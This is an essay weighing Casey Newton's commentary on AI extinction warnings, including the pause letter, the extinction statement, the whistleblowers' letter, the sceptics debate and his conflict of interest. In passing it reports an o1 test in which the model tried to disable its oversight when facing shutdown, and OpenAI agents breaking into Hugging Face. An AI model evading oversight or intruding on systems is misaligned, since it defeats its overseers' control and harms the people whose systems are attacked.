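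These accounts are mostly compatible, since people can hear about an idea for years before they believe it, and AI safety covers a lot besides extinction. Newton also recalled that the Bing conversation "drew a fair amount of ridicule". On this reading, the events of 2023 made people familiar with existential risk, but it did not become a respectable subject until the events of 2026.

The subtitle of the September column calls existential risk "Once a fringe obsession of Bay Area rationalists", meaning the online community that had been debating AI risk long before ChatGPT. That description was reasonable in, say, 2015, but not after the heads of three frontier labs had signed the extinction statement. Newton may have been right that most people did not take the signatories at their word. But his evidence for a sudden change is mainly the reaction to two posts on X, one of which he had misjudged.

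Other writers noticed the change. In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, Merchant (2026) reported a week of questions about extinction from people who do not usually talk about AI. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in the left-wing American magazine The Nation, Futrelle (2026) urged readers to be afraid and lawmakers to regulate aggressively.

But not everyone who discussed the extinction claim agreed with it. Merchant thinks that AI will not exterminate humanity, although he suspects the idea may help the movement against big technology companies. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, called it a story that the AI industry had imposed, and wanted people to challenge it. Newton wrote that public sentiment about AI was "only really moving in one direction". That may well be true of hostility to AI companies, but as Merchant and Ball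 show, people can criticize the industry without believing that AI will cause extinction. The 159 million views of Coxon's post do not measure how many viewers agreed with him.

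## How Newton judged the motives behind the warnings

Newton has usually tried to judge a warning about AI separately from whoever gives it. He accepted the pause letter's argument despite his reservations about its backers. In March 2023, he wrote in Platformer that he applied "a pretty steep discount" to anything Elon Musk said. He called the letter's false signatures an embarrassment for a group worried about AI deception, and he relayed a Forbes report that the Future of Life Institute got most of its money from Musk, who had AI ambitions of his own.

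Newton could judge the case for a pause apart from the people making it, because he had seen the fake pictures and the new products for himself. The extinction statement is harder to separate from its signatories, because it contains no argument and gets nearly all of its force from them.

### Musk, the false signatures and the institute's money

Newton had good reasons to discount Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and left on poor terms in 2018. By July 2023, before the letter's proposed six-month pause would have ended, Musk had launched a competitor, xAI. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*, reported that Musk had never expected the labs to comply. But Fortune (2023) traced his warnings back to at least 2017, when he tweeted that AI was a far bigger risk than North Korea. He may well have believed what he signed and also liked the idea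 of OpenAI pausing its work.

Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* lists Sam Altman, Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun among the false names. Brandon Gorrell of Pirate Wires, a technology publication, also saw the names of Bill Gates and the rapper Ja Rule. Anthony Aguirre, vice-president of the Future of Life Institute, told him that the Altman and Gates signatures were fake and that the institute had tightened its checks, but Altman's name then appeared again. In its FAQ, the institute blamed the early leak of the letter and vouched only for the names at the top of the list. A real signature from Altman would have been big news, since he would have been asking his own company to stop, but the fakes have no bearing on whether AI was moving too fast.

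The funding claim was wrong. Forbes had taken it from Reuters, which later corrected its article, *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, to say that the Musk Foundation was a major donor, not the primary one. The mistake probably came from a list of donors for 2021. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, the foundation was the largest listed donor that year, with about $4.2 million. But Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million that year, about 160 times as much, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute*. The institute's *Finances* page calls Buterin "our largest donor by far". In 2022, the year before the letter, the institute received only $21,898 in donations, so it depended little on new money from Musk.

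Musk had ties to the institute. He gave it $10 million in 2015, according to Vice, and Fortune (2022) listed him as an adviser. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter. Newton could fairly have called Musk an important early backer with a possible interest in the outcome, and that description would still have justified some suspicion.

### Warnings as advertising

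Newton took the advertising argument from Emily Bender. In this argument, people who hear that a technology might end humanity infer that it must be extremely powerful, and investors, customers and governments then take its makers more seriously. Merchant calls this "doom marketing". It explains someone's motive only if that person stands to gain, and if the gain outweighs what they lose by frightening people, who may stay away from the product or demand stricter laws.

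The pause letter doesn't fit well with the claim that the warnings were meant to promote AI companies. Nobody from OpenAI had signed it when Vice reported on it, and the institute counted more than 1,500 professors among the signatories, most of whom presumably had no AI company to promote. It also counted more than 1,800 chief executives, so this reply doesn't apply to every signatory.

But Bender's complaint, as Newton reported it, was about the letter's effect. The letter could make AI companies look more powerful than they were even if the signatories didn't intend that, so defending their motives does not answer her. She also said on Twitter that the letter misused her research, which was about the harm that existing language models do to people, the information ecosystem and the environment. Rebutting her point about hype requires showing that AI is as powerful as the warnings imply.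 In 2023 the institute could say only that nobody knew the upper limit. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, it became much harder to argue that such warnings exaggerate what AI can do, though that one attack does not establish that AI could kill everyone.

The extinction statement fits the advertising argument better, because Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all had products to sell. The best reply comes from the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), who argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that some of these people were worried before they had companies. Amodei took part in a debate about the risks of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, by Grace and colleagues. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly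 permanent loss of power.

This is decent evidence that the lab heads were sincere, and good evidence that others shared their worry. Their companies may still have gained from the warnings, since a chief executive can sincerely believe something that is also good for business.

### Warnings as a distraction

Other critics thought that talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whose work the pause letter cited, told Reuters that ignoring "active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". Sasha Luccioni, her colleague at Hugging Face, called the letter misdirection in an interview with Vice. She wanted companies to disclose more about their training data, and she wanted laws on where and when people can use language models.

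Warnings about extinction can distract from present harms only if concern about one competes with concern about the other. For example, if lawmakers spend a hearing on extinction, they have one fewer for discrimination. To call the distraction deliberate, a critic also has to identify someone who benefits when people neglect present harms. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan came close to that charge when he tweeted that people had "repeatedly strategically deployed" long-term worries, although he considered the worries valid.

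The pause letter only partly fits. It raised questions about propaganda and lost jobs, and its proposals on liability, watermarks and auditing would help with existing harms. However, Timnit Gebru, who had led AI ethics work at Google, pointed out that the letter called for a pause on models beyond GPT-4 and did not address many of the concerns about GPT-4. That is also a fair criticism of Newton's column.

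The extinction statement is more vulnerable than the pause letter to the charge of distracting from present harms. It mentions none, and some signatories' companies were causing the harms that critics wanted people to discuss. The institute replied to the charge against its own letter that people can care about present harms and future risks at the same time, and this reply works for both appeals. The institute also pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act and for a US government framework for managing AI risk.

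None of the critics quoted by Reuters or Vice offered evidence that concern about extinction reduces concern about other harms. It might increase it, as Merchant suspects. Within a week, Newton's attention moved from a fake picture of the Pope to a letter about losing control of civilisation. My guess is that the two kinds of concern compete for time in a single hearing or news cycle but reinforce each other over several years.

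### Warnings as a bid for regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Here, a large lab would persuade lawmakers that AI is too dangerous for just anyone to build. Lawmakers would then require licences or tests that small labs couldn't afford, and the large lab might help write those requirements.

The pause letter is nearly the reverse of this. It would have stopped the leading labs first, and their heads did not sign. Altman complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", as Fortune (2023) reported. A self-interested explanation fits better if competitors wanted the leaders to wait while they caught up. Musk and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI might both have gained from that, though Mostaque said he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea. Tegmark called the suspicion about Musk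 "quite hilarious". Answering a question about other countries, the institute argued that six months was too short for anyone to catch up.

Some signatories of the extinction statement could have benefited from regulatory capture, but the statement proposed no rules. Any capture would have to happen later, through the laws that lab heads requested separately. Altman, for example, had asked the Senate for regulation two weeks before the statement was released. It is reasonable to suspect the lab heads of seeking rules that favor them, but the statement is poor evidence of this.

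Examining each proposed law is better than guessing at motives. A rule that applies only to very large training runs costs the frontier labs most, whereas a licence that every developer needs would hurt small companies more. These costs fall on the same companies whether or not a signatory is sincere, so someone could believe the warning and still oppose the law that a lab wants.

### The demand for specifics

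By June 2024, Newton expected more from people who issued warnings. On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, six of them anonymously. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking about risks, and asked AI companies to commit to four things:

- not to use agreements that ban criticism over risks, or punish critics financially;
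- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body;
- to support open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

In Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, Newton called himself "naturally sympathetic" to insiders who warn about problems that have not happened yet, since journalists often do the same. But he found the charges thin. The one specific complaint in the New York Times story about the whistleblowers' letter was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Newton thought the AI safety argument had become "a bit tedious", because the harms so far had been more funny than terrifying. He wanted the signatories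 to connect their fears to particular products and decisions, and to explain what safe development would look like. On Mastodon, he wrote that if the safety crowd wanted more people to take them seriously, "they need to get more specific".

This was a little unfair to the letter. Its demands were specific and concerned the right to speak, not how to build AI safely. Newton himself noted that confidentiality agreements might explain the missing details. He had also accepted the 2023 pause letter, which did not define a "more powerful" model.

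Still, it makes sense to expect more detail from insiders. An outsider who argues that AI is moving too fast relies mostly on public facts, which readers can check, while an employee who calls a company reckless is asking readers to trust knowledge they don't have. Newton therefore concluded that current and former employees should be able to talk openly about the risks they saw. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, had refused to sign a non-disparagement clause when he left OpenAI, which according to Alexander could have cost him $2 million in equity. His refusal is good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show what he saw at the company.

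### The quarrel with AI sceptics

Six months later, Newton criticized people who doubted the technology itself. Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* divides critics of AI into two camps. One, which he associated with outside commentators, holds that AI "is fake and sucks". The other, which he associated with people who build or study AI, holds that it "is real and dangerous". Newton sided with the second.

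To show that AI was real, Newton cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, the $250 billion that technology companies planned to spend on infrastructure the next year, and uses such as detecting tuberculosis from a patient's voice. To show that it was dangerous, he quoted Amazon's chief security officer, who said hacking attempts against the company had risen from about 100 million a day to 750 million in six or seven months. He also cited OpenAI's tests of its o1 model. When testers made it appear that o1 would be shut down while pursuing its goal, the model tried to disable its oversight in 5% of cases. Newton thought sceptics focused too much on what AI couldn't do, and that the best reason to worry about AI companies was that "they might actually succeed".

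The evidence for usefulness was good. The Amazon figure was weaker because it counts attempts rather than damage and does not show how much of the increase came from AI.

Paris Marx, who writes about the technology industry, replied in Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences*. Marx called the two camps a straw man, since AI can be both bad and dangerous, and accused Newton of repeating industry talking points. Newton's examples were mostly positive, and Marx thought many of the stories Newton linked to did not support his claims. Marx also brought up cryptocurrency. In 2021 Newton had wondered whether crypto sceptics were simply too old to want to understand a new technology, but by January 2024 he deeply regretted keeping an open mind about it.

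Marx then made a version of the capture argument, writing that journalists who accept that superintelligence is coming encourage the kind of regulation that suits the industry, and that this is why Altman had promoted the idea so hard. Marx did not identify a rule that would suit the industry in this way. Marx also credited Newton with not ignoring present harms and praised Newton's reporting on content moderators.

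Other critics objected to Newton's division into two camps. Benjamin Riley, an educator quoted in Willison's *11th December 2024* (2024), counted at least nine groups of sceptics. Marcus, in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, complained that Newton never engaged deeply with his arguments about the limits of language models. Marcus is hard to place in Newton's scheme, because he doubted that these models would lead to superintelligence but had signed the pause letter that Newton supported. Newton also agreed with him that AI needed its own regulator.

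Newton responded in Platformer's *What I learned from the “AI is fake and sucks” debate*. According to Marx, he denied being ignorant of AI's drawbacks and cited his reporting on subjects such as deepfakes. Marcus, in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, wrote that he still considered the framing fair.

I think the critics were right about the framing, and Marx's point about crypto was a good reason to be wary of Newton's enthusiasm. But Marx also called artificial general intelligence "little more than a sci-fi dream" and saw little reason to expect generative AI to keep improving exponentially. Newton's warning against planning only for a world in which progress stalls has held up much better.

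### "Lousy messengers"

In early September 2026, after a weekend of worried blog posts from OpenAI, Newton returned in a column to the question of who was giving the warnings. Its subtitle described frontier labs as "lousy messengers on AI safety" whom "it would be foolish to ignore". Two days later, he summarised why he had called the companies flawed messengers, saying that people could reasonably accuse them of marketing, blame-shifting and regulatory capture, among other things.

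Newton had not listed blame-shifting among his criticisms in 2023. Presumably he meant that a company can describe dangerous AI as everyone's problem, or the government's, while continuing to build it. The charge could hold even if the warnings were sincere, and it fits the labs well, since they chose to train the models.

Newton's position also combines his two earlier ones. In December 2024 he had given more weight to people who worked on AI because they knew it best, but the same people often have the most to gain from how the public sees it. The labs have information nobody else has, so ignoring them would mean ignoring some of the best evidence. One way to use that evidence is to trust a lab more when its disclosure hurts it. OpenAI had little to gain from admitting that its agents had hacked other companies. A forecast from OpenAI that only careful companies like itself can manage superintelligence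 would deserve much less trust.

Distrust has practical effects even when a warning is true. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, identified distrust as the critical barrier to a pause, because few people trusted the industry or the safety advocates who came from inside it. Later that month, ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) raised the question of what the companies had to gain. Newton could choose to judge the argument separately from the people making it, but a pause would need the support of many people who don't make that distinction.

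### Newton's tie to Anthropic

Newton acquired a conflict of interest of his own. According to Platformer's *Ethics policy*, his boyfriend started as a software engineer at Anthropic in January 2025, and they got engaged in February 2026. They live together and share household expenses but otherwise keep their finances separate. Newton writes that his fiancé found the job independently, does not tell him confidential information and is not a source. He links to the disclosure at the top of any column mainly about Anthropic, its competitors or the AI industry.

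The relationship with Anthropic therefore has no bearing on what Newton wrote about the two appeals in 2023, or on the June 2024 column. The attack on AI sceptics also predates the job, though only by about a month. The relationship does bear on everything he wrote in August and September 2026, including his columns on the Hugging Face attack, which embarrassed Anthropic's main competitor, and on Coxon, who accused Anthropic itself of recklessness.

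Some publications are stricter. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* bars a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company from covering that company directly, but allows the reporter to write about its competitors with a disclosure. Newton could have written about OpenAI's agents under that rule, but probably not about Coxon's resignation.

It is hard to tell how the tie would affect his judgment. It might make him gentler on Anthropic, or more inclined to believe its employees when they say they are frightened. In the Coxon column, at least, he did not soften the accusation against Anthropic.
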